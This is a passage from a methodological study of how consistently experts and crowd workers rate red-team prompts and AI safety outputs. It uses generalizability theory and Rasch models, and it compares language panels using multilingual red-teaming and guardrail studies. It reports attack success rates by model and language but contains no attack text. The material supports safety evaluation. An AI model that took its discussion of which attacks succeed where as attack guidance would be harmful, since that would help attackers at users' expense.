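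| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal views. A rubric that gives each attack technique a name and one sentence of explanation may have the same problem. But detailed guidelines can make raters agree on a bad rule, as Aroyo and Welty warn. This risk is smaller for technique fidelity than for realism, because the team is asking whether the prompt meets the team's own definition.

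### The reply from measurement

Measurement specialists can accept that raters have different perspectives and still ask for evidence that a particular disagreement reflects them. If it does, a rater's judgment should recur when the same rater sees the prompt again, or when other people with similar experience rate it.

This is a serious test, because people often contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate held for a yes/no question about realism, two raters with identical views would also disagree on about a quarter of the prompts, only because each rater's own answers vary.

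Some perspectivists already apply a version of the test. Aroyo and Welty label workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally don't agree with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that they don't penalise anyone for getting a difficult batch. In a panel of three, however, this rule could exclude the only person who knows a certain kind of attacker. That person might give the same scores every time, but nobody else on the panel would have the similar knowledge needed to confirm them.

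A rater who repeats a judgment isn't necessarily right, since someone who has misunderstood the rubric will probably misunderstand it again a month later. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people label the links between parts of a text, describes a proposal to add a round in which annotators explain their labels, so that researchers can separate mistakes from real differences. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) suggests checking whether annotators are self-consistent or having them deliberate afterwards. Prompt reviewers could start by writing a sentence to explain each unusually high or low score, which would take little time.

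### Modelling groups of raters

An analyst can turn the dispute into an estimate by adding rater groups to the generalizability model. Suppose several fraud investigators and several forum moderators rate the same prompts for realism. The prompt-by-group component, σ²(pg), measures how far the two groups consistently differ about particular prompts. The remainder, σ²(pr:g,e), combines noise with differences between raters in the same group. Perspectivists expect the first component to be large. If it is close to zero, a rater's group does not help explain disagreements about particular prompts.

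With n raters in each group, the reliability of the difference between the groups' averages, from one prompt to another, is

σ²(pg) / [σ²(pg) + σ²(pr:g,e)/n].

If the two components are 0.20 and 0.50 (invented figures), this is 0.55 with three raters per group and 0.83 with 12. A team with three raters per group could therefore establish that the groups differ in general but still be unsure which prompts they differ on.

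Raters have to be grouped by relevant knowledge. For realism, that probably means the attackers they have dealt with, not age or gender, and demographic groups explain little in many text-rating tasks. Xu and Jurgens also warn against the ecological fallacy of assuming that an individual holds their group's average view. They favour partial pooling, in which the estimate for each rater also draws on other raters' scores. The estimate for a moderator who has rated only five prompts would then be close to the moderators' average, while the estimate for one who has rated 500 would depend mainly on their own scores.

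Models that predict individual annotators' ratings may still serve dissenters poorly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* and found that predictions were generally better for annotators who tended to agree with others. The people whose views perspectivists most want to preserve therefore tend to be harder to predict, so a team that wants dissenters' opinions of a new prompt should ask them.

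### Accepting or rejecting a prompt

Someone still has to decide whether each prompt goes into the test set. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge the same need for decisions, and say they introduced arbitration because red-teaming requires clear safety recommendations.

Reporting the full distribution of ratings also requires many ratings per prompt. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the pattern of answers stabilized, and Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of beliefs requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators. Fifteen ratings for each of TELUS Digital's 2,500 sampled prompts would come to 37,500 ratings per criterion. With only a few experts, the distribution is very imprecise. If one of three randomly chosen specialists rejects a prompt, the share of all such specialists who would reject it could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If four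 of 12 reject it, the range is still about 10% to 65%.

Basile and colleagues list several weak perspectivist methods, one of which is to collect at least 12 ratings and discard any item without a statistically significant majority. With yes/no verdicts from 12 raters, at least ten would have to agree. This is reasonable for technique fidelity, where a split vote suggests that the prompt or the rubric is unclear. For realism, it would remove every prompt that only some raters recognise from experience, including the one with the teenagers' slang.

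A team can store the individual ratings and reasons but give users a single verdict, using a different rule for each criterion. It might reject a prompt when most raters say it doesn't carry out its technique, but keep a prompt whose realism is disputed if a rater can name a relevant kind of attacker who writes that way. Keeping an unrealistic prompt wastes some effort and may distort the attack success rate, while discarding a realistic one can leave a real attack untested. Before looking at the scores, the team would have to decide which mistake is worse.

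## How much ratings vary by rater and by prompt

No published study appears to have measured how much of the variation in experts' ratings of red-team prompts comes from the prompt, the rater and everything else. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, AI-generated images and social media posts. Most of these raters were crowd workers or other non-specialists, and they judged harm rather than prompt quality. Their ratings still give an idea of how much variation can come from each source, and how much of it raters' backgrounds explain.

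### Shares of variance in six datasets

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets of safety ratings in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They began with a multilevel model with the same form as the one-criterion model in generalizability theory, but with an item, such as a conversation, in place of the prompt. Where a dataset sorts its items into many topics, the model also has a component for topics.

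In DIVE, 593 people rated how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images. Raters account for 21% of the variance (0.36 of 1.71), images and their topics for 22% (0.33 and 0.05), and the residual for 57% (0.97).

The table shows the same calculation for six of the datasets. Saakyan and colleagues used logistic models for the last three, which have yes/no ratings. A logistic model puts raters and items on a log-odds scale and does not estimate a residual variance, so these rows use the conventional value of π²/3, or about 3.29. Their shares are not directly comparable with those in the first three rows.

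| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Rater share | Item share | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Harm in AI-generated images | 593 | 21% | 22% | 57% |
| D3 | Offensiveness of online comments | 4,075 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Severity | How upsetting 66 harmful topics are | 1,416 | 34% | 12% | 54% |
| CREHate | Hatefulness of online posts | 1,037 | 7% | 53% | 41% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 40% | 11% | 49% |
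| DICES-990 (306 conversations) | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 42% | 19% | 39% |

The item shares include the share due to topics. The CREHate row adds up to 101% because of rounding. For DICES-990, the item share leaves out the harm level that experts assigned to each conversation; including it would add a few percentage points. Some analyses exclude "unsure" answers, so they may understate disagreement about borderline items.

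CREHate is the only dataset in which the items clearly account for more of the variance than the raters. In the three datasets with graded scales, more than half of the variance is residual. The models cannot separate this residual variance into differences of opinion and noise.

The size of the residual limits how much correcting for severity can help. If different people rate each item, an average of three ratings has a dependability of about 0.46 in both DIVE and D3. Reaching 0.80 would take 14 raters per image in DIVE and 15 per comment in D3. Even a perfect correction for severity would lower both numbers only to 11.

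The rater share is about six times as large in CulturalFrames as in CREHate, partly because items vary less in CulturalFrames. CREHate has a fairly even mix of posts that most people call hateful and posts that most people don't, so its posts differ widely. In CulturalFrames, an average rater would call an average image stereotypical only about 3% to 8% of the time, which leaves little room for the images to differ. The rater component is also about five times as large in CulturalFrames, at 2.68 compared with 0.53.

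In PRISM, another of the eight datasets, each person rated only their own conversations with a chatbot, so an analyst cannot tell whether a conversation was unsafe or the rater had an unusual opinion of it. A prompt review has the same problem if only one specialist rates each prompt.

### Five raters and 100 conversations

The many-facet Rasch model can show which raters are severe and how far apart they are, which a share of variance cannot. Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied it in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* to data from DICES-350, a companion to DICES-990. DICES-350 contains 350 conversations in which people tried to draw unsafe replies from a language model. The researchers picked five raters and 100 conversations at random and analysed the raters' answers (no, unsure or yes) to six questions about harm, bias,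 misinformation and similar faults.

In this analysis, a severe rater is one who reports less harm. The five raters' severities ran from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. This range of 2.49 means that the most lenient rater's odds of choosing the more harmful of two neighbouring answers were about 12 times the most severe rater's. Pairs of raters gave identical answers only 28% to 63% of the time. Yet all five raters' infit values were between 0.89 and 1.16, which suggests that each rater was consistent.

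Niu and colleagues argue that classical measures, in which they include kappa, the intraclass correlation (ICC) and generalizability coefficients, can describe consistency but cannot adjust for rater effects. The example partly supports them. Low agreement alone does not show whether one person rates differently from the rest or all five disagree about particular conversations, while the Rasch results point to one rater who hardly ever reported harm. But comparing the raters' average scores would also have identified that person.

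The Rasch analysis gave a separation index of 11.87, which means it measured the differences in severity between raters precisely. Niu and colleagues interpret the index as evidence of at least ten distinct levels of severity, but five raters can have at most five. The six questions also didn't form a single scale, so a rater's overall severity figure could hide the fact that they readily report misinformation but seldom report bias.

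DICES-350 can also be used to test larger panels, because each of its 104 raters judged all 350 conversations. In simulated panels drawn from these raters, average "reliability" rises from 62.2% with three members to 70.3% with ten. Of 12 combinations of Asian, White and other raters, only one with eight members and one with ten pass 70%. These results don't establish that a team needs at least eight people from varied backgrounds, or that even such a team can't do much better than 70%.

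The percentages don't support that conclusion, because they come from comparisons between pairs of raters and from majority votes. They don't measure how much of the variance in an average score reflects real differences between conversations. If the average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.62 in that sense, the average of ten would have one of about 0.85, so 70% is not a ceiling for ten raters. The larger panels were also more diverse, so it is hard to tell whether size or diversity raised the figure.

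### What raters' backgrounds explain

Groups of raters can differ noticeably, on average, in how often they judge conversations unsafe. In DICES-350, Asian raters did so 39.1% of the time, White raters 28.7%, and the remaining raters 33.9%. These rates do not measure accuracy, since someone who called every conversation unsafe would have a rate of 100%.

These averages are a poor guide to individuals. When Saakyan and colleagues added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to their models, the rater component fell by an average of 5.25% across the eight datasets, or 4.5% without the two in which demographics did not significantly improve the model. It fell by only 0.8% in D3, which has by far the most ratings but no information on ethnicity. About 95% of the variance in severity therefore remains among people with the same recorded demographics.

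Saakyan and colleagues also grouped raters by cultural zone, a set of countries with similar values and history. This reduced the rater component by an average of 5.08%. Cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets even after the models accounted for demographics, so the effect is probably real. The largest reduction, 18.4%, was in CulturalFrames, but people from each culture rated a different set of images in that dataset, so some of the apparent difference between raters could come from the images.

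In DICES-990, the difference in severity between raters in India and the United States was large, but it explained little of the variance among raters. The Indian raters' odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about 2.9 times the American raters', a difference of 1.05 logits. Across all raters, severity had a variance of 3.57, or a standard deviation of 1.89 logits, so many American raters were still more likely to call a conversation unsafe than many Indian raters. A difference of 1.05 logits between two groups of equal size adds only (1.05/2)², or 0.28, to the variance. In the actual data, adding the raters' cultural zone to the model reduced the rater variance component by 7.6%.

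These models only test whether one group gives higher ratings overall. They have no term for groups that disagree about particular items, so that disagreement is part of the residual, even though it is the kind perspectivists most want to preserve.

A second analysis by Saakyan and colleagues comes closer to measuring it. They divided countries into four quadrants, according to whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values and towards economic security or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that a majority in exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. About 10% of items in most of the datasets met this definition. The average across six datasets was 10.5%, but it fell to 3.4% when they required a probability above 0.7 and to 0.4% when they required one above 0.9.

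The 10% figure is probably too high as an estimate of real cultural disagreement about particular items. If exactly half the people in each of two quadrants would call a post unsafe, the quadrants do not differ, but with three raters from each, the minimum in the study, the method would still label the post culturally sensitive about 22% of the time. Some items could also receive the label because one group of raters is more inclined to call anything unsafe. In DIVE, D3 and DICES-990, about 65% of the culturally sensitive items were unsafe only to raters from traditional, security-minded countries, who also reported more harm in general than raters from secular, self-expressive countries. Saakyan and colleagues describe the results as a rough estimate.

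### Why significant differences disappeared in POPQUORN

Some earlier findings about raters' backgrounds are weaker than they looked because the analysis did not account for differences between individuals. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found a clear example in POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments that people rated from 1 to 5 for offensiveness. Its creators, Pei and Jurgens, had reported that ratings differed by race, age and other characteristics. Their model had a separate intercept, or starting level, for each comment but not for each rater.

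Maurer and colleagues reproduced that model and then added an intercept for each annotator as well. Of the 16 coefficients for gender, race, age and education, 14 were statistically significant before they added the annotator intercepts and none were afterward. The coefficients themselves hardly changed, as these examples show.

| Group | Coefficient without annotator intercepts (standard error) | Coefficient with annotator intercepts (standard error) |
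|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–29 | −0.300 (0.045) | −0.297 (0.159) |
| Aged 60–64 | 0.196 (0.051) | 0.190 (0.180) |
| Black or African American | 0.183 (0.045) | 0.187 (0.160) |

The standard errors grew because each annotator rated about 50 comments. Suppose a lenient 27-year-old gives 50 low ratings. Without annotator intercepts, the model counts them as 50 independent pieces of evidence that people in their late twenties are lenient. But they all reflect one person's leniency, and another 50 ratings from that person would add almost no information about the age group. With an intercept for each annotator, the precision of a comparison between groups depends mainly on how many people are in them.

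The change in the standard errors also gives a rough idea of how large the differences between annotators were. A common approximation is that ignoring such differences understates the variance of a group estimate by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the variance, after allowing for items, that is due to raters. The standard errors grew about 3.56 times, so the factor is 3.56², or 12.7. With m at 50, ρ is about 0.24. The components for DIVE and D3 give similar values, 0.27 and 0.28. For comparing groups, POPQUORN's 13,036 ratings are worth only about 1,000 independent ones.

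The reanalysis leaves open whether the groups differ, because the dataset has only 262 annotators spread over many categories. For annotators aged 25 to 29, a 95% interval for the difference from the reference group runs from about −0.61 to 0.02 of a point, which includes both a substantial difference and none. The cultural differences that Saakyan and colleagues found are more convincing because their models do include an effect for each rater, and D3 alone had more than 4,000 raters.

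Maurer and colleagues also tested whether patterns recur with new annotators. They randomly divided D3's annotators into two halves with similar characteristics and fitted the same model to each. Only about half of the effects that stood out appeared in both. Many of these effects were interactions, such as women giving higher ratings to comments with certain gendered slurs. A team that sees such a pattern in a panel of five should be very cautious about generalizing it to a whole group.

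How strongly people valued protecting others from harm mattered by itself in both halves. People of the same age and gender can differ greatly in this. Some of the remaining variance between raters may therefore reflect their values, and it would be wrong to dismiss all of it as error.

In a review with a fixed standard, which Röttger and colleagues would call prescriptive, differences in severity between raters are still error. The outcome for a prompt should not depend on who read it, even if that person's view is sincere and stable.

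### Experts rating prompts

The crowd studies probably overstate how much experts would disagree about technique fidelity. For DIVE, Saakyan and colleagues deliberately used people's answers about whether an image was harmful to them personally. A specialist who checks a prompt against a written definition of role-play has much less room for personal opinion. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hateful posts suggests that detailed guidelines could greatly reduce disagreement. Judging realism is closer to the crowd workers' task, so its residual could stay large even with a good rubric.

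Training may not remove differences in severity. The 18 German essay raters in the Council of Europe chapter had extensive training, but their severities still covered more than four logits, so a team should measure severity after training instead of assuming that the differences are gone. The five DICES raters covered a smaller range, 2.49 logits, but this does not show that trained raters are worse, because 18 raters will usually spread further than five and the two scales are different.

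Experts can make smaller errors and still have a lower reliability coefficient, as in the invented batch of uniformly good prompts. The DIVE components give a single rating a dependability of 0.22. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training halves both the rater component and the residual, while a good generator cuts the variance between prompts to a fifth of that between the images. The standard error of a single rating falls from 1.15 points to 0.82, but dependability also falls, to 0.10. The rater share rises slightly, from 21% to 24%, although the raters now agree more closely about the right level. Such a narrow range of prompt quality is plausible, given the high naturalness ratings for MSafeTemp's prompts. A team planning a prompt review therefore needs the components themselves, in points on its own scale, rather than percentages copied from the table.

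Small panels are also a problem because one unusual person provides a third of the ratings in a panel of three, whereas a few unusual people barely affect the crowd datasets, which have from 119 to more than 4,000 raters. If two panels of three were drawn from D3's raters and scored identical comments, their averages would typically differ by about 0.4 of a point because of differences in severity alone. Experts with shared training would probably differ less, but nobody has published a figure for how much less.

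### The missing data

A fairly small study could provide that figure. Eight specialists who work in the same language would each score the same 60 prompts for realism, technique fidelity and fluency. A few weeks later, each would score 20 of them again without seeing their earlier scores. That makes 640 readings, about a quarter of the number TELUS Digital needed to review 2,500 prompts once.

Because every specialist scores every prompt, an analyst could estimate how much of the variance in each criterion's scores comes from prompts, raters and the residual. The repeated scores could then be used to split the residual into rater-by-prompt interaction and random error. Most of the 60 prompts should be a random sample of the generator's output, so that the prompt component describes what reviewers normally see. The analyst should treat any prompts with known faults separately, because they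 would inflate that component.

Eight people would still give only a rough estimate of how much severity varies between raters. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate. With 20, the range would narrow to between about three-quarters and one and a half times the estimate. Few organisations have 20 specialists in one language, but several could pool their results if they used the same rubric and some of the same prompts.

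The study should also record which kinds of attacker each expert has dealt with, since age and gender explained so little of the variation in the crowd datasets. It should publish every individual rating, with a code for the rater and the prompt, so that other researchers can separate the sources of variation themselves.

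## Whether language gaps come from the prompts or the raters

Suppose Italian prompts average 4.2 for fluency and German prompts average 3.8. The generator may write better Italian, the team may have hired unusually strict German reviewers, or German reviewers in general may expect more of a text than Italian reviewers do. If each reviewer rates only prompts in their native language, all three explanations fit the scores equally well, and no statistical model can separate them. The team has to share reviewers or prompts between the languages, or else make an assumption about the reviewers or prompts that it can't test with the scores.

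### Variance in a nested design

In such a review, raters and prompts are both nested in languages. The score that rater r gives prompt p in language l is

X(prl) = μ + ν(l) + ν(p:l) + ν(r:l) + ν(pr:l,e),

where the colon means "nested in". ν(l) is how far the language's average lies above or below the overall average. The next two terms compare the prompt's quality and the rater's leniency with those of others in the same language, and the last term is the remainder. If raters scored several languages, an analyst could separate a rater's general severity from any extra severity towards one language. In the nested design, ν(r:l) contains both.

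The object of measurement is now the language. With n(p) prompts and n(r) raters per language, the reliability of the language averages is

σ²(l) / [σ²(l) + σ²(p:l)/n(p) + σ²(r:l)/n(r) + σ²(pr:l,e)/(n(p)n(r))].

Rater severity counts as error even if the team only wants to rank the languages, because a strict panel lowers only its own language's average. The generalizability and dependability coefficients are therefore equal.

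For an invented case, take the components of the earlier Italian study (0.40 for prompts, 0.10 for raters and 0.50 for the residual) and add 0.04 for languages. With 500 prompts and three raters per language, the error variance is

0.40/500 + 0.10/3 + 0.50/1,500 = 0.0008 + 0.0333 + 0.0003 = 0.0345 (rounded),

and the reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0345), or 0.54.

| Prompts per language | Raters per language | Error variance | Reliability |
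|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 0.0345 | 0.537 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 0.0334 | 0.545 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.0109 | 0.786 |

Reading ten times as many prompts barely improves the reliability, because about 97% of the error variance in the first row comes from having only three raters. Even with unlimited prompts, the reliability can't exceed 0.55 with three raters.

With 500 prompts and three raters per language, the standard error of the gap between two languages is √(2 × 0.0345), or 0.26 of a point. The 0.4-point difference between Italian and German is about one and a half standard errors. An analyst who treated each language's 1,500 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.037 and conclude that the gap was beyond doubt. Maurer and colleagues found the same mistake in POPQUORN, in a comparison of age groups.

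Hiring ten raters per language reduces the effect of happening to choose strict raters, but not the effect of a standard that all the specialists in a language share. ν(l) includes both that standard and the real quality of the prompts, so both contribute to the 0.04 variance. If half of the 0.04 came from group standards and the two sources were unrelated, prompt quality would account for only 0.27 of the variance in the averages with three raters, and 0.39 with ten. That share could never exceed 0.50, however many raters the team hired. A new panel of native speakers would probably reproduce the ranking of languages, but the ranking would still partly reflect the raters' shared standards.

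Differences in strictness between rater groups can also hide a real gap. If the Italian prompts are half a point better than those in another language, but the Italian specialists are half a point stricter, the two languages will have the same average rating.

### Unconnected groups in a Rasch analysis

The many-facet Rasch model can't correct for differences in severity between the five panels, because they share no raters or prompts. Each panel has its own arbitrary zero point, so adding one logit to both the German prompts' quality and the German raters' severity, and changing nothing else, would leave the predicted scores the same.

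According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a page in Linacre's manual for the Facets software, the program reports one of infinitely many solutions that fit such data equally well and warns that only measures within the same connected group are comparable. The standard errors and fit statistics are unaffected, so the results otherwise look normal. Using the same three criteria in every language doesn't connect the panels either. It lets the analyst compare the criteria's difficulties, but not prompts or raters across languages.

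Winsteps' *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data* gives the example of Russian students who take Russian test items and American students who take American ones. If the Russians score higher, they may be more able or their items may be easier. The page's "quick (but arbitrary)" fix is to add imaginary test-takers whose answers link the two groups. This removes the ambiguity by assuming that the groups match at some point on the scale, so it adds no evidence about whether they do.

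Other software may give no warning. A typical mixed-effects model has an average for each language and a random effect for each rater, and it assumes that the rater effects have an expected value of zero in every language. The program therefore attributes any difference in severity shared by a language's raters entirely to the language. Bayesian priors that centre the rater effects on zero lead to the same result.

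### Fixed and random languages

A team needs to estimate the 0.04 only if it cares about languages beyond the ones in its data. TELUS Digital's client had prompts in five languages. If it only needs to know about those five, it can treat language as a fixed facet and report each language's average and the gaps between them, with standard errors that still allow for the choice of raters. The gaps could still reflect differences between the rater panels, because treating language as fixed doesn't make the panels comparable.

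A vendor that wants to advertise a generator as equally good in any language must treat language as a random effect, with the tested languages representing others. Five languages are too few to estimate the variance between languages precisely. If language averages follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their variance runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate (4/11.14 to 4/0.484, where the divisors are chi-squared cutoffs with four degrees of freedom). Ten languages would narrow the interval to between 0.47 and 3.3 times the estimate.

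In the invented case with three raters, the expected variance of the observed averages is 0.0745, of which 0.0345 is error. If the five averages had exactly that variance, the interval would run from 0.027 to 0.62. Subtracting the error leaves between zero and 0.58 for the language component. So the generator could be equally good in every language, or its quality could vary between languages with a standard deviation of three-quarters of a point.

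English, French, Italian, German and Spanish are all widely used European languages with plenty of text for training a generator, so a small variance among these five would be weak evidence about languages with far less text, such as Khmer.

### One judge for four languages

A language model can read many languages, so a team could use the same rater for all of them. Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) did this with Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer prompts in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*. For each language, they paired 500 direct translations of English seed prompts with 500 versions of the same seeds that a generator called CAGE had adapted to local conditions. GPT-4.1 scored every prompt for plausibility, which is close to realism. It answered five yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether the method was practical, and the score was the number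 of yes answers.

| Language | Translated prompts | Adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 4.22 | 4.80 |
| Japanese | 2.84 | 4.37 |
| Thai | 3.08 | 4.26 |
| Khmer | 4.49 | 4.88 |

Among the translations, Khmer averaged 1.65 points more than Japanese. The translator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may have produced less plausible Japanese, though the opposite would have been less surprising because Khmer has far less digital text. GPT-4.1 may also judge each language by a different standard, for example by missing implausible details in a language it reads less well. A single human judge reading all four languages could have the same fault. Choi and colleagues also do not state outright that all four languages used the same 500 seeds, and they describe the matching as a way to compare translated and adapted prompts.

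If GPT-4.1 simply added a fixed bonus to Khmer scores, the gap between Khmer and Japanese should have been the same for translated and adapted prompts, but it shrank to 0.51 for the adapted ones. This suggests that the Japanese translations themselves, or how GPT-4.1 scores translated Japanese, contributed to the larger gap. The evidence is limited because the Khmer translations were already within 0.51 of the maximum and had little room to improve.

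The Japanese translations of the toxic-language prompts scored 0.56 out of 5 for how well they fitted that risk category, while the Korean ones scored 4.73 and the Khmer ones 4.63. The translator may have softened the Japanese, or GPT-4.1, which gave all the scores, may have failed to recognise it as toxic. Cultural and linguistic experts agreed on the scoring criteria in advance and reviewed the adapted prompts, but did not score them. A few readers of Japanese could probably tell which explanation is right by checking a sample of the translations.

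Comparing translated and adapted prompts within each language is safer, since a judge's general leniency towards Japanese would affect both. The comparison could still mislead if the judge reacts to local names and places whether or not they make the prompt more plausible.

### Separate human panels

The two clearest examples with human panels come from ratings of model responses, not prompts. In one, one person accounts for most of a regional difference. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, generated requests for disinformation in English and Spanish for the United States and in English and Hindi for India. Two of the researchers coded a sample of responses for each country, and GPT-4o scored the same responses. Fleiss' kappa across the two people and the model was 0.962 for the US sample and 0.650 for the Indian one.

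Agreement on disinformation was lower for India because one of its two coders was very conservative, not because disinformation there is harder to judge. The other coder agreed perfectly with GPT-4o. A response counted as a successful attack if it scored at least 4 out of 5. Lowering the cutoff to 3 raised kappa to 0.985, so the conservative coder had mostly given a 3 where the others gave a 4 or more. The lower cutoff isn't necessarily better, since a 3 meant a neutral response. If the conservative coder had been the only one for India, attacks there would have seemed less successful. Most of the languages in the MSafeTemp check had just one volunteer, so nobody could have spotted a similar problem in them.

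Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) collected far more data in *Same Model, Different Weakness*. They took 363 attack scenarios in US English, had native speakers translate them into Mexican Spanish, and sent both versions to four AI models, with and without images. Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language for harm, producing 52,272 ratings. Nobody rated both languages. If any rating above "not at all harmful" counts as a success, the attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time in English and 22.6% in Spanish.

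Ford and colleagues report that the panels were about equally consistent, but equally consistent panels can still have different standards. They chose nine of the 12 available English raters to match the Spanish panel on age and gender. This probably did little to equalise severity, because demographics explained only about 5% of the rater component in Saakyan and colleagues' datasets. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.785 for the English panel, 0.670 for the Spanish one and 0.533 for the two together. Ford and colleagues attribute the low pooled figure to the large number of harmless responses, but that doesn't explain why it is lower than either panel's own figure. The calculation may have treated the English and Spanish responses to a scenario as the same item, in which case real differences between the responses would count as disagreement between raters.

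Their better argument is that the order of the models changed between languages. In English, attacks succeeded more often against Pixtral Large (50.5%) than against Qwen Omni (31.2%), but in Spanish they succeeded more often against Qwen Omni (35.6%) than against Pixtral Large (32.0%). If the Spanish panel were uniformly more lenient, both rates should have fallen, but Qwen Omni's rose.

This shows that uniform leniency can't explain all of the gap between languages, but it could still explain much of it. The table gives the difference in harm ratings between Spanish and English for each model, in logits, where a positive number means more harm in Spanish. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which the Spanish panel was 0.5 logits less inclined to report harm.

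| Model | Reported difference | Difference after adding 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | −0.59 | −0.09 |
| Pixtral Large | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Qwen Omni | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Qwen Omni and Pixtral Large differ by 1.23 logits in both columns. The same people rated both models within each language, so their severity cancels out of the difference. But the average across the four models changes from −0.30 to 0.20, which would make Spanish the more dangerous language. Ratings from separate panels can show that a language affects some models more than others, but they can't determine the language's overall effect.

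The same reasoning applies to prompt generators. If separate Italian and German panels each score two generators, the team can tell whether one generator's advantage is larger in Italian, but not whether Italian prompts are better in general. Even the first conclusion fails if a panel judges some kinds of text more harshly than others. Ford and colleagues found that role-play attacks were less successful in Spanish and attacks with harmful images were more successful, which they attribute to how developers train the models. The Spanish raters may also have been more tolerant of harmful material in a fictional frame, or the translations may have been less persuasive.

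### Anchors in a model of AI guardrails

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* goes further in separating the sources of a language gap. The study has no panels of human raters. Instead, 61 configurations of AI models answered 315 prompts in each of ten languages, ten times each, and the analysis models the chance of a safe response. For configuration j, prompt i and language L, the log-odds of a safe response are

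α(i) × {[θ(j) + δ(j,L)] − [β(i) + γ(L) + τ(i,L)]}.

θ is the configuration's general safety and δ is its departure from that level in a particular language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. α is a slope, which is larger for prompts that separate safe configurations from unsafe ones more sharply. The analysis sets γ, δ and τ to zero for English.

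Every configuration answered in every language, which links the languages better than any team of human specialists could. Even so, adding 0.3 to γ for Thai and subtracting 0.3 from τ for every Thai prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. To resolve this ambiguity, the researchers used 40 anchor prompts that they assumed were about equally difficult in all ten languages after accounting for γ. They chose the prompts that showed the least sign of behaving differently from English in a statistical test, and gave their τ values a narrow prior centred on zero. They had first tried a standard procedure for finding anchors, but it found none after they removed the prompts that nearly every configuration handled alike. When they kept those prompts, the procedure found some anchors, but γ and τ were then almost impossible to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.943.

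The researchers tested their method of choosing anchors on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had shifted. When half the prompts had shifted, with equal numbers becoming harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were shifted prompts. When half had shifted in the same direction, 60% of the anchors were shifted prompts, which is worse than choosing at random. When so many prompts shift together, the shift looks like a property of the language and the unchanged prompts look unusual.

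This is a serious problem for prompt quality because a generator that writes stilted German will probably make most of its German prompts worse. An automatic search for prompts that "behave the same" could then choose the stilted ones as anchors. It is safer for people to choose anchors on other grounds before they see the scores.

A second limitation is that GPT-5.2 judged whether the responses were safe. If it was stricter in Thai, γ would include that strictness. In a check of 30 responses per language, GPT-5.2 agreed perfectly with two evaluators in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, where the check relied on Google Translate. In Chinese, Bengali and Thai, where native speakers read the responses, average kappa was between 0.73 and 0.80. The samples are too small to prove that the judge varies by language, but a check that relies on translation may miss what a native speaker would notice.

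### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to assume that the panels are equally severe on average, which attributes the whole 0.4-point gap between Italian and German to the prompts. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* also describes the opposite assumption. If an exam assigns candidates to essay topics at random, an analyst can assume that the groups of candidates are equally able and attribute any gap to the topics. In a prompt review, the equivalent is to assume that the prompts are equally good in every language, so the German panel must be 0.4 points stricter. Linacre advises trying both assumptions, which at least shows how much the result depends on the choice.

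It is risky to assume that the two groups of raters are equally severe. In DICES-990, raters in India and the United States differed in severity by about one logit, though they were crowd workers judging conversations. A team with no better option can report how large a difference in severity would remove the gap. A gap of 0.4 points would disappear if German specialists were 0.4 points stricter, which is quite possible, but a two-point gap would be much harder to explain that way.

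Shared seeds make it more plausible that prompts are equally good across languages, because each language has a version of the same attack. They help with technique fidelity, since a role-play should survive translation, but they don't keep fluency constant and may not preserve realism or even meaning. In the guardrail study, native speakers found notable translation problems in 11% of 945 prompts, including one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it. Some faithful translations also referred to things foreign to the new language's readers, such as US Social Security numbers. Shared seeds also do little to reduce the error in the language averages. In the invented case, removing all differences between prompts would raise the reliability only from 0.537 to 0.543.

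Bilingual raters link the two languages more directly because the same person scores both, but they may overlook faults in their weaker language. Suppose the Italian prompts are 0.4 of a point better, and everyone is 0.3 too lenient in their second language. Native Italian speakers will find a gap of only 0.1, while native German speakers will find one of 0.7. Averaging the two gives the correct 0.4, so a team should recruit equal numbers of each. The average will be wrong if the German speakers miss more in Italian than the Italian speakers miss in German.

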